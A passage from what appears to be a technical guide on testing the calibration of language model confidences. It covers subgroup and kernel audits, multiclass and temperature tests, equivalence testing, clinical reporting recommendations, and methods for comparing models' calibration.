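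Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, learn the subgroup from the data instead. They use part of the test set to train several models that predict an item's residual from its features. They then sort the remaining items by predicted residual, from largest to smallest, and keep a running total of each actual residual multiplied by the predicted one. If the predictions correspond to a real subgroup, the total climbs at first and then levels off. The test statistic is the highest value the total reaches. It is again a weighted sum of residuals, but the weights are learned from a separate part of the data.

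The test's cutoff comes from simulating marks from the stated probabilities. With a single split of the data, this keeps the false-alarm rate at its stated level for any sample size. A version that rotates the roles of the parts uses the data better, but its guarantee holds only for large samples. The test can also allow a tolerance, looking only for subgroups miscalibrated by more than, say, five points. This answers an objection, reported by Lane, that with a large enough sample a test will reject perfect calibration for any real model, however small its errors.

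In simulations, this test detected miscalibration more often than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test and other tests that searched for subgroups, in some settings twice as often as a search that sorted items into bins. But the miscalibrated subgroups in those simulations made up 30% to 80% of the population. If a quarter of 100 items were held back for testing, as in the simulated single-split methods, a subgroup containing a fifth of the items would have only about five in the final test, too few to detect anything but a drastic error.

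### The kernel audit of October 2026

Dey and colleagues' method, RADAR, includes an audit that neither defines subgroups nor trains a model to predict residuals. It relies on a kernel, a function k that gives a high value to two answers with similar features and a low value to two dissimilar ones. If the model has a hidden weakness, similar answers tend to have residuals of the same sign, so the products of their residuals are positive. With one answer per question, the statistic is

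average of r_i r_j k(z_i, z_j) over all pairs of different questions

where r is a residual and z the features of an answer. For a model without hidden errors, the products average zero. The debiased calibration error has the same structure, with a kernel that counts only pairs in the same confidence bin. Kernel tests also exist for the probabilities of several answer options.

Suppose that in the minutes-and-hours example the kernel is 1 for two questions of the same type and 0 otherwise, and that a fifth of the questions involve the confusion. The statistic then averages 0.051. With 100 questions, its standard deviation for a model without hidden errors is only 0.0019, so the audit would easily detect the problem. If the model were instead right on 60% of the questions that involve the confusion and 85% of the others, the average would be 0.0032, less than two standard deviations from zero,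 and the audit would often miss the problem. With a kernel that compared only the confidences, the statistic would average zero in both cases.

When there are several answers per question, the audit averages the residual features within each question, then multiplies averages only from different questions. To get a cutoff, it subtracts the overall average from each question's contribution, multiplies the contributions by random normal numbers, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only as the number of questions grows. On a small set with one answer per question, null simulation from the stated confidences gives a safer cutoff.

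The kernel determines which errors the audit can find. In a controlled experiment, Dey and colleagues used two confidence levels and two equally common subgroups. When the subgroups' errors cancelled at each level, a kernel that included the subgroup detected them and one based on confidence alone did not. When the error was a plain distortion of the confidences, the kernel based on confidence alone was more powerful. An evaluator who suspects a model is weak at unit conversions, for example, has to record which questions involve them and include that in the kernel before marking the answers. Dey and colleagues also proved that passing the audit does not guarantee that the remaining errors are small.

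## Testing the probabilities of several answer options

The tests so far use one confidence per item. On a multiple-choice question, a model can give a probability for every option, and the probabilities for the unchosen options may be wrong even when the confidence in the chosen answer is right. Some evaluators read these probabilities from the model's outputs, as *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) does for four answer choices. Others ask the model to state them, as did Michael and colleagues, who divided each probability by the total when they didn't add up to 1.

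### Three kinds of calibration

Top-answer calibration requires that the option a model chooses be right as often as the probability the model gives it implies. Per-option calibration requires this of every option separately, so when a model gives option B a probability of 20%, B must be right 20% of the time. Full calibration applies to the whole set of probabilities at once, so among questions where a model gives its four options 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, those options must be right 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the time. Lane calls these confidence, class-wise and multiclass calibration. Some papers call full calibration "strong calibration", which means something different in the medical hierarchy described earlier.

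With two options, the three kinds of calibration are equivalent. With more, a model can have top-answer calibration without per-option calibration. Suppose a model always gives its chosen option 80%, and is right 90% of the time when it chooses A and 70% of the time when it chooses B. If it chooses them equally often, it is right 80% of the time overall, which matches its confidence, but its probabilities for A and B are both wrong.

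Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, constructed an example of miscalibration that is harder to detect. A model choosing among three options gives six different sets of probabilities, each equally often. Each row below shows one set, with each option's true probability in brackets after the stated one.

| Option A | Option B | Option C |
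|---|---|---|
| 10% (20%) | 30% (20%) | 60% (60%) |
| 10% (0%) | 60% (70%) | 30% (30%) |
| 30% (20%) | 10% (20%) | 60% (60%) |
| 30% (40%) | 60% (50%) | 10% (10%) |
| 60% (70%) | 10% (0%) | 30% (30%) |
| 60% (50%) | 30% (40%) | 10% (10%) |

The top answer always has a stated probability of 60%, and it is right 60% of the time on average. Each option is also calibrated on its own. For example, when option A has 10%, it is right 20% of the time in one row and never in the other, which averages 10%. But none of the six stated sets of probabilities matches how often the options are right. A chi-square test that compared the counts of right options within each row would have 12 degrees of freedom and need about 175 items to detect this mismatch with 80% power.

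Whether such errors matter depends on how people use the lower probabilities. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, give the example of a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4. Predictions of (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) both make grade 1 the most likely, but the chance of a grade 3 or 4 tumour is 20% in the first and 40% in the second, which could change the treatment. Someone who only wants to know whether to accept a model's answer to an exam question can ignore the lower probabilities.

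### Reducing to right or wrong

The simplest approach is to keep only the probability of the model's top answer and mark that answer right or wrong. All the earlier tests then apply, with the same power and false-alarm rates. This is usually the best choice on a small set, because a test of the full probabilities has to check for many more possible errors with the same few items. Even if a model used only multiples of 10%, it could assign 286 different sets of probabilities to four options.

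Reducing the options to the top answer discards information about which option was right when the model was wrong. Suppose the questions in the 100-item example had four options, and the model gave half of the probability left over from its top answer to its second choice and a quarter to each of the other two. If the top answer had a probability of 0.80, the others would have 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. If the model's probabilities are fully calibrated, the second choice should be right on about half of the 23 questions that the model got wrong. The tests of the top answer give the same results whether the second choice was right on all 23 or on none.

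An evaluator can test this separately by looking only at the wrong answers. In the example, if the model is calibrated, the number of correct second choices follows a binomial distribution with probability one half, so 17 or more out of 23, or 6 or fewer, would reject calibration at the 5% level. Accurate models make few errors, so this test is weak on most small sets.

Sun and colleagues define a compromise, top-1-to-k calibration, which requires the k highest probabilities to be jointly calibrated. Setting k = 1 gives top-answer calibration, and k = 2 adds the second choice while still ignoring less likely options.

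### One test per option

To test the calibration of one option's probabilities, the evaluator treats the probability of that option as the confidence and marks each item 1 if the option is the right answer and 0 otherwise. The mean, slope or joint test then works as before. With four options, the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests lowers the level of each test from 5% to 1.25%, and it is valid even though the tests are related. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a hospital study, used the same correction when it compared calibration intercepts and slopes between groups of patients.

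A test at the 1.25% level needs about 1.4 times as many items for 80% power as a test at the 5% level. Suppose the model in the example chose each letter equally often but gave option A five percentage points too much probability on average. Detecting this bias would take about 330 questions, while detecting a ten-point bias would take about 80.

In a task with fixed categories, such as sorting texts by emotion, each option has its own meaning, and a model may give one of them too much probability. On a multiple-choice exam, the letters have no meaning, so a test of option A detects only a bias towards the first position. An evaluator can instead sort each question's options by probability and test the probabilities of the model's first choice, second choice and so on.

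Several tests are still needed when the options are pooled. With four options each, 100 questions give 400 pairs of probability and mark, but the four pairs from one question are not independent. A pooled mean test cannot detect miscalibration, because each question's probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one option is right, so its residuals always sum to zero.

### A shift and a scale for each option

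The calibration intercept and slope have a counterpart for several options. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, published in February 2026, picks one option as a baseline and works with the log-odds of every other option against it. If x_j is the stated probability of option j, x_c that of the baseline, and g_j and g_c the corrected probabilities, then

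log(g_j / g_c) = a_j + b_j × log(x_j / x_c)

Each option except the baseline has its own shift a_j and scale b_j, so c options need 2(c − 1) parameters. With two options, this is the ordinary regression with an intercept and a slope. A calibrated model has every a_j = 0 and every b_j = 1. The likelihood-ratio test works as before, except that an item's log-likelihood is the log of the probability given to its correct option. With enough items, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 2(c − 1) degrees of freedom, which is 6 for four options and 18 for ten.

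The paper's simulations used ten options and 400 to 5,000 items, with 1,000 data sets per setting. The simulated error was a shift in a single option, which multiplied its odds relative to the baseline by up to 1.4. The test rejected more often as the shift or the number of items grew. Detecting even the largest shift with 80% power would take more than 1,500 items if the ten options were equally common. The simulations do not show how the test behaves with fewer than 400 items.

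A case study applied the test to a neural network that sorts photographs into ten categories. The researchers adjusted its probabilities by temperature scaling, which makes all of them more or less extreme by a single factor. They fitted the factor on 8,000 images and checked the result on 2,000 others. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.035 to 0.020, which tied for the lowest of the methods they compared. The likelihood-ratio test still rejected the adjusted probabilities, with a p-value of 0.002. The researchers traced this to the cat and dog categories, which need their own shifts. ECE didn't reveal the problem because it uses only the top probability, regardless of its category.

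The paper's other main example is closer in size to a language model evaluation. A random forest, a model that averages the votes of many decision trees, predicted which of seven weight categories a person belonged to. On 132 held-out people, the test gave a p-value of 0.014. However, the test has 12 parameters and the random forest made only about 28 errors, so the chi-square approximation may be well off in either direction. An evaluator should replace it with null simulation, which draws a right option for each item from its stated probabilities and refits the test's model each time. The data also determined some parameters poorly. On the 396 people used to fit a correction, one category had an estimated scale of 4.7, with a standard error of nearly 1. A random forest's vote shares can also be exactly zero, and the log-odds then depend on the small value used in place of zero.

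### Why the baseline matters

The choice of baseline affects the fit here, unlike in an ordinary multinomial regression. Suppose C is the baseline, all shifts are zero, and the scales are 1 for A and 0.5 for B. On a question with stated probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for A, B and C, the corrected odds against C are 2 for A and √2 for B, so A is 1.41 times as likely as B. On a question with stated probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, A is only 0.35 times as likely as B. If B were the baseline, the corrected odds of A against B would depend only on their stated odds, which are even on both questions, so no choice of shifts and scales could reproduce both ratios.

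In large samples, the false-alarm rate is correct whichever option is the baseline, but the power and the p-value depend on the choice. The February 2026 paper found this effect very small in practice. Evaluators should still fix the baseline in advance, just as they fix the bins or the clipping value. Choosing an option whose probability is rarely near zero keeps the log-odds from becoming extreme.

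Medical researchers had already encountered this problem. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) avoid it in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* by letting each option's corrected log-odds depend on the stated log-odds of all the others. The result no longer depends on which option is the baseline, but the number of parameters rises to c(c − 1) for c options, or 12 for four options and 90 for ten. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* uses a smaller clinical version with one intercept and one scale per option, as the February 2026 test does.

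Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a pregnancy not visible on ultrasound has failed, is in the womb or is ectopic. Researchers had developed it on only 197 women, 12 of them with ectopic pregnancies. On 873 women at another London hospital, its two calibration slopes were 0.63 and 0.44, so its predicted risks were much too extreme. The paper cites a minimum of 100 to 200 cases of the rarest outcome, based on evidence from models with two outcomes, and this data set had 126 ectopic pregnancies. An exam on which each of four letters is the correct answer equally often would need 400 to 800 questions to meet the same minimum.

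Giving all options the same scale b also removes the dependence on the baseline, because each corrected probability is then proportional to e^(a_j) × x_j^b whichever option is the baseline. With c options, this version has c parameters. Setting all the shifts a_j to zero leaves the scale as the only parameter.

### Testing a single temperature

A test of that one remaining parameter suits small sets. Temperature scaling replaces each probability p_k with

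p_k^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. Values of T above 1 make the probabilities more even, and values below 1 make them more extreme. If the stated probabilities fit the outcomes best at T = 1, they are neither too extreme nor too moderate overall. With two options, 1/T is the calibration slope with the intercept held at zero.

The score test asks whether a small change in temperature would improve the fit. For one item, the log-likelihood is (1/T) log p_true − log Σ p_j^(1/T), where p_true is the stated probability of the right option. Its derivative with respect to 1/T, at T = 1, is

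s = log p_true − Σ p_k log p_k

Each item's score is s = log p_true − Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the model's probability for option k and p_true is its probability for the right option. The sum is the average value of log p_true if the stated probabilities are correct, so s averages zero for a calibrated model. The variance of s is then Σ p_k (log p_k)² − (Σ p_k log p_k)². The evaluator adds up s over the items, divides by the square root of the summed variances and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. A negative result means overconfidence, because the model gave the right options lower probabilities than would be expected if its stated probabilities were correct.

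The quantity −Σ p_k log p_k is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how uncertain they are, and −log p_true is the log loss. The test therefore checks whether average log loss equals average entropy. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies the same equality for whole passages of text and finds that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers entropy, raises log loss, and leaves the largest models with too little entropy. The adjustment is intractable for text because it requires a sum over all possible passages, but for a question with four options the sum has four terms.

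The next table applies the test to the 100-item example, with the remaining probability divided among the other three options as before.

| Top probability | Items | s if first choice right | s if second choice right | s if third or fourth right | Variance per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.58 | −0.52 | −1.21 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 0.49 | −1.59 | −2.29 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 0.32 | −2.57 | −3.26 | 0.96 |
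| 0.95 | 20 | 0.20 | −3.44 | −4.13 | 0.76 |

The 77 right answers contribute 29.3 to the sum, whose standard deviation is 9.15. The rest depends on which of the 23 wrong answers had a correct second choice, so the result can vary even when the right and wrong marks stay the same. If the second choice was right on 12 of them (four at each of the three lower levels), the sum is −15.3, which gives z = −1.67 and a p-value of 0.10. The estimate of 1/T is then about 1 − 15.3/83.8 = 0.82, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.2. If the second choice was right on all 23, z is −0.83 and the p-value is 0.40. If it was right on none, z is −2.58 and the p-value is 0.01.

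Temperature scaling adjusts a network's internal scores, called logits, but it can also be done using only the probabilities. The logits equal the logarithms of the probabilities plus a constant, and the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The method can therefore be used on a random forest, although the February 2026 paper says it can't because it requires logits. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) fitted temperatures using logits recovered from stored probabilities in this way. The average temperature was 2.8 for the study's encoders, which are conventional text classifiers, and about 1.4 for Jev and OpenAI Decisions, two systems that return a probability for each option. Strands 2B, with an average of 0.8, was slightly underconfident.

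### What one parameter costs and saves

To reach 80% power at the 5% level, a chi-square test with six degrees of freedom needs about 1.7 times as much evidence as a test with one. If the model's only error is that all its probabilities are too extreme, the six-parameter likelihood-ratio test for four options therefore needs 1.7 times as many items as the temperature test. The factor is 2.2 for seven options and 2.6 for ten. The temperature test loses this advantage when much of the error is of another kind. With four options, the six-parameter test is more powerful if less than about 58% of the evidence it can detect concerns temperature.

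The table gives the number of items needed for 80% power with the example's probabilities, and includes the mean test on the top answer for comparison.

| True temperature | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Items, temperature test | Items, mean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 24 points | 20 | 20 |
| 1.4 | 12 points | 75 | 90 |
| 0.8 | −6 points | 220 | 240 |

Testing the probabilities of several answer options requires only modestly fewer items than the mean test, because most of the information about temperature comes from whether the top answer was right. An evaluator who has only top-answer confidences can therefore detect temperature errors almost as well.

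The temperature test misses some calibration errors. The formula for s can also be written as Σ (y_k − p_k) log p_k, where y_k is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The weight on each residual, log p_k, depends only on that option's own probability, so the sum averages zero whenever every option is calibrated on its own. The test therefore can't detect the error in the table by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, however many items there are. The neural network's temperature-scaled probabilities would also have passed the test on the images used to fit the temperature, because fitting sets the sum to zero.

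Options with a stated probability of exactly zero cause no difficulty unless one of them is right, in which case the stated probabilities are wrong outright. If an option with a probability of 0.0001 is right, it contributes about −9 to the sum, enough to determine the result on a small set. Null simulation gives a more reliable p-value when one item dominates the sum like this. The evaluator can also drop the logarithms and use p_true − Σ p_k², which is Spiegelhalter's test for several options. This quantity also averages zero under calibration, and it stays between −1 and 1. In the example, with 12 second choices right, the test gives z = −1.72.

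Subtracting Σ p_k² is essential because the average probability of the right option can rise while calibration gets worse. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* takes a rise in this average as a sign of better calibration. If a calibrated model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the right option's probability averages 0.42. If it instead gave the first option 1 and the others 0, the average would rise to 0.60, but the model's confidence would be 40 points too high.

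*Intern-Decision* (2026) uses a different method to reduce the number of items needed. It tests a model on 96 cases for which the exact probability of every outcome is known, so the evaluator can compare the model's probabilities directly with the true ones, without chance variation in the marks. Applying a temperature of 1.99, fitted on separate data, lowered the expected ECE by 0.124 and improved results in all six question categories. Such cases allow precise measurement of how a model handles known probabilities, but its calibration on factual questions could differ.

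### Kernel tests of the whole set of probabilities

Widmann and colleagues devised a test that can in principle detect any failure of full calibration. It extends the kernel statistic for a single confidence, described earlier, to whole sets of probabilities. Each item's residual becomes a list with one number per option, y_k − p_k. For each pair of items i and j, the evaluator multiplies the residuals option by option and adds up the products, then weights the total by how similar the two sets of probabilities are:

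average of k(p_i, p_j) × Σ (y_ik − p_ik)(y_jk − p_jk) over all pairs

Their experiments use the kernel k = exp(−distance/ν), where ν is the median distance between predictions. With enough data, the calibration error estimated with this kernel is zero only if the model is fully calibrated. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) extends the method to predictions that are not choices among options.

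They tested the method on 10,000 simulated data sets from each of three models, with 250 items and ten options. The version that takes its p-value from the statistic's large-sample distribution, approximated by resampling, kept false alarms near the stated rate and had good power. Another version, which uses a bound that holds for any sample size, had very little power. The bound is especially loose on a small set, a weakness that null simulation doesn't have. Suppose a model gave option A a probability of 100% on each of 100 questions, and when A was wrong, the right answers were spread evenly over the other three options. The test using the bound would reject calibration only if the model were wrong on at least about 72 questions.

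In these results, a simulated test based on ECE rejected the calibrated model too often. The test used consistency resampling, which redraws the predictions with replacement before it draws the outcomes. This likely caused the false alarms because repeated predictions occupy fewer bins, which lowers the simulated ECE and makes the real ECE look unusually high. The null simulation recommended earlier doesn't have this problem, because it keeps the actual predictions and redraws only the outcomes.

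Because the kernel test looks for many kinds of error, it has less power against any particular one. In the six-row table's example, with 100 questions and a kernel that compares only items with identical probabilities, the statistic would average just 1.3 times the standard deviation it would have if the model were calibrated. For tens of items, testing the top answer or the temperature is a better choice, unless the evaluator has a specific reason to suspect errors in the lower probabilities.

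### One confidence, or no fixed options

If a language model gives only one confidence per question, the evaluator can test only top-answer calibration. Dividing the remaining probability equally among the other options would allow the temperature test to run, but it adds no information. With four options, the test reduces to a weighted sum of the ordinary residuals, with weights of L + log 3, where L is the log-odds of the confidence, so the evaluator might as well test the intercept and slope directly. Asking the model for a probability for each option adds information, but it may change the model's confidence in its top answer, so the result would apply to the new prompt rather than the original one.

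In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, GPT-6 Luna and a small Qwen model answered in free text without probabilities, although the categories were fixed. For the Qwen model, the study computed the probability of each category name from the name's tokens. Open-ended questions have no fixed categories, so the evaluator can instead sample the model repeatedly and group the answers by meaning, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. The largest group's share of the samples is the confidence, and its answer is the one to grade.

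Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used this method on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step first were not reliably calibrated. Most models in use have had further training and often reason before answering, so evaluators can't assume that these models' shares are calibrated.

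These shares also contain chance errors. If two answers are equally likely and the evaluator draws ten samples, the more common answer's share averages 62%, although its true share is 50%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses a separate block of samples to choose the answer. Measuring that answer's share in the remaining samples removes the upward bias.

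The slope would still be misleading. Suppose the true share is 80% on every question and the answers are right 80% of the time. In ten samples, the observed share would vary, reaching 100% on about one question in nine. Accuracy would be 80% whatever the observed share, so the fitted slope would be close to zero even though the model is calibrated. The mean test is more robust, but with ten samples per question its usual standard error is too small, so a nominal 5% test would reject a calibrated model about 8% of the time. Calculating the standard error from the observed spread of the residuals corrects this when there are enough questions. For the slope, the evaluator needs many more samples per question, or a null simulation that also redraws the samples.

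## Reporting a result and comparing models

The p-value from a calibration test is not enough to establish whether a model is calibrated. In the 100-item example, the mean test gave a p-value of 0.17 and did not reject calibration. Accuracy was 5 points below mean confidence, and the approximate 95% interval for accuracy minus confidence was −12 to +2 points. These data are compatible with perfect calibration, but also with overconfidence of 12 points. The interval uses the spread that the marks would have under calibration. Estimating the spread from the residuals instead widens the interval to about −13 to +3 points.

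Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a result can be non-significant either because there is no meaningful difference or because there is one that the sample is too small or too variable to detect. Medical papers often overlook the second possibility. *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, a systematic review, covers 26 models, about ten of which were checked for calibration, most often with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The review describes non-significant p-values from these tests, some as high as 0.986, as showing adequate calibration, but then warns that the test may miss meaningful errors in small samples.

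With a large test set, by contrast, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 10,000 items and the example's mix of confidences, a gap of one percentage point has a p-value of 0.006. The test correctly detects the miscalibration, but few users would act differently because of one point. Readers can see how small the gap is from the 95% interval, 0.3 to 1.7 points, but not from the p-value alone.

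### Showing that an error is small

To support a claim that a model is calibrated, an evaluator needs a test that starts from the opposite assumption. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the error is larger than some margin Δ, and rejecting it is evidence that the error is small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests, with a margin based on the smallest effect that would matter. For the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, the steps are:

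1. Fix the margin Δ before seeing the marks.
2. Test at the 5% level whether the gap is above −Δ.
3. Test at the 5% level whether the gap is below +Δ.
4. Claim calibration to within Δ only if both tests reject their null hypotheses.

This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. In the example, the 90% interval runs from −11 to +1 points, so the data do not show that the model is calibrated on average to within even 10 points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), where ECE stands for electrical and computer engineering, uses the 95% interval, which is slightly stricter.

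Equivalence tests need many items. If the model is perfectly calibrated and has the example's mix of confidences, the test needs about 115 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points, 455 within 5 points and 1,260 within 3 points. With 100 items, the 90% interval extends 6 points on either side of the estimate, so no result could show equivalence within 5 points. Showing that the calibration slope is within 0.2 of its ideal value would take about 2,500 items.

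The same guide advises basing the margin on a practical criterion instead of a round number. For calibration, the criterion can come from the decision the confidence is used to make. Suppose a company accepts answers given at 90% confidence, and loses four times as much on a wrong answer as it gains on a right one. It profits as long as more than 80% of these answers are right, so it can tolerate 10 points of overconfidence at that level. Only overconfidence matters to the company, so one of the two one-sided tests is enough. With 30 such answers, at least 28 would have to be right to show that the true share exceeds 80%, and the model in the example got 22 right. Even a model whose true share is 90% would get at least 28 right in only 41% of test sets.

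An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always pick one wide enough to pass. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) discusses what to do when the evaluator did not set a margin in advance. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops theory for margins calculated from the data, partly using the e-values described earlier. In the simplest case, the evaluator reports the smallest margin that would have passed, which is 11 points in the example. This is a valid upper limit on the size of the gap, but readers still have to decide whether it is small enough for their purpose.

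Like the mean test, an equivalence test on the average gap can miss errors that cancel.

### What clinical researchers recommend

Clinical prediction researchers favour estimates and plots over p-values. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) advise anyone testing a model on new patients to focus on the calibration curve, intercept and slope, and to avoid the Hosmer–Lemeshow test because its p-value does not show the type or extent of miscalibration. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call for a calibration plot with a smoothed curve and a confidence interval, covering the whole range of predictions. They also expect some miscalibration whenever researchers apply a model to new data, so the hypothesis of perfect calibration is usually false.

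*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) reviews 32 performance measures and lists four things as essential to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of how useful the model is for decisions, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. The preprint, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), gives the individual ratings.

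| Tool | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration plot | Recommended | Most insightful, especially when smoothed and shown with confidence intervals |
| Calibration intercept and slope | Not essential | Harder to interpret, and only a partial assessment |
| ECE | Not essential | Conceals the nature and direction of the error |
| Brier score | Not essential | Separate measures are more informative, but it is convenient for comparing models |
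| Hosmer–Lemeshow test | Outdated | Shows neither the direction nor the size of the error |

The intercept and slope were a main focus in 2019 but are now rated optional, as is ECE. According to the preprint, calibration tests in general will often mislead, in both small and very large samples.

A calibration intercept shows whether a model overestimates or underestimates, and its interval shows how firm the evidence is. ECE shows neither. In the preprint's case study, a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer had an ECE of 0.091 on 894 women, almost the same as the 0.09 in the 100-item example. But its calibration intercept was 0.81 (95% interval 0.62 to 1.01), so it clearly underestimated the risk, whereas the language model in the example appears overconfident but may be neither overconfident nor underconfident.

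The recommended smoothed curve is impractical for most small test sets. The 100-item example has 23 wrong answers, far below the 200 suggested for a flexible curve. When a model uses only a few confidence values, an evaluator can instead plot the share of right answers at each value, with an interval around each share. The table uses the Wilson interval.

| Confidence | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
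|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| 0.80 | 22 of 30 | 73% | 56% to 86% |
| 0.90 | 22 of 30 | 73% | 56% to 86% |
| 0.95 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

The plot would show the shortfall at 0.90 and how uncertain the estimates are at the other levels. With four intervals, there is a fair chance that at least one will exclude the stated confidence even if the model is calibrated, so a single miss is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it would be if only one interval had been tested.

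The review recommends net benefit as the measure for decisions. For a language model, it is the share of all answers that are right and accepted by the user, minus t/(1−t) times the share that are wrong and accepted, where t is the confidence threshold for accepting an answer. At a threshold of 80%, the user in the example accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones out of 100, so net benefit is 0.64 − 0.16 × 4 = 0. Accepting no answers would also give zero. If the model were calibrated, the expected net benefit would be 0.30. But the standard error is about 0.18, so this shortfall could also be due to chance.

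### Comparing two models on the same items

To claim that two models differ in calibration, an evaluator has to test the difference itself. One model passing and the other failing means only that their p-values fell on either side of 0.05. Suppose a second model answers the same 100 questions with the same confidence on each one and gets 74 right. Its gap is −8 points and its mean test has a p-value of 0.03, so it fails the test that the first model passed, even though it got only three fewer answers right. If the first model alone was right on 12 questions and the second alone on 9, the difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +12. An exact test of whether a split of 12 to 9 could be chance gives a p-value of 0.66.

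Comparing models on the same questions makes the difference more precise, because hard questions tend to lower both scores. In this example, treating the two sets of answers as independent would widen the interval from 9 points on each side to about 12. Paired resampling keeps this advantage for any measure:

1. Store both models' confidences and marks for each question together.
2. Draw as many questions as the test set contains, with replacement, and use the same draw for both models.
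3. Compute the measure for each model and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

The evaluator draws whole questions if the set contains several answers per question, and whole source texts if questions share them. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether to compare signed gaps or their absolute sizes. If one model is overconfident by 5 points and another is underconfident by 5, their signed gaps differ by 10 points, but the two models are equally far from calibration.

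Resampling is less reliable for ECE. In the ovarian cancer study, Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model on the same women and obtained an ECE of 0.017. The bootstrap interval ran from 0.019 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate. Subtracting one model's ECE from another's removes only part of the bias. On a small set, the difference in gaps or in Brier scores is safer because both are simple averages over the items.

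The preprint warns against comparing models using results from different data sets, so two published calibration errors from different benchmarks are weak evidence of which model is better calibrated. It also notes that comparing models' calibration often takes more data than assessing the calibration of one model.

### Comparing many models

When a leaderboard compares many models, large differences in ECE are more likely to arise by chance. Suppose 15 perfectly calibrated models, with independent errors, each answered 100 items with the example's mix of confidences. Their ECEs would typically range from about 0.02 to 0.10, and chance alone would determine their ranking.

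Comparing every pair among 15 models takes 105 tests. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/105, the next with 0.05/104 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% and never rejects less often than testing every p-value against 0.05/105. But the first comparison still needs a z of about 3.5. An evaluator who only wants to know whether new models differ from an existing one can name the existing model as the reference in advance, which leaves 14 tests.

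*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests whether calibration is harmed by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It compares eight small models before and after two kinds of quantisation on five data sets, which gives 80 changes in ECE. Eleven of the 95% intervals, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, excluded zero, and about four would do so by chance alone. Six of the eleven changes were improvements and five were losses, so quantisation had no consistent effect on calibration.

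They used equivalence tests with 90% bootstrap intervals instead of treating the other 69 changes as evidence of no effect. Of the 80 changes, 48 were within a margin of 0.02 and 68 within 0.03. They justified these margins as well above the average ECE change of 0.0035 from running the same configuration twice, and well below the largest loss in the study, 0.154. The weakness is that bootstrap intervals for ECE can be unreliable, although each comparison was paired.

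### Does accuracy confound the comparison?

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that ECE and the Brier score favour more accurate models even when their confidence behaves no better. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q, and its accuracy a is below q, its ECE is q − a, which falls as a rises. Its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q), which also falls as a rises if q is above 0.5. In 40 comparisons between pairs of models, the further one model's accuracy was above the other's, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (correlation −0.67, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.45).

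The ACE method offers three ways to control for accuracy. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers so that its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. If the accuracies are a_A and a_B, with a_A higher, model A's right answers get weight a_B/a_A and its wrong answers get weight (1 − a_B)/(1 − a_A). The third has both models rate the same pool of candidate answers.

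In 72% of 120 combinations of model pair, data set and source of confidence, at least one of the three controls reversed the ECE ranking. Reversals were more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points. The comparisons were between larger and smaller models and between versions with more and less reasoning, so some reported calibration advantages of large or reasoning models may come from their higher accuracy.

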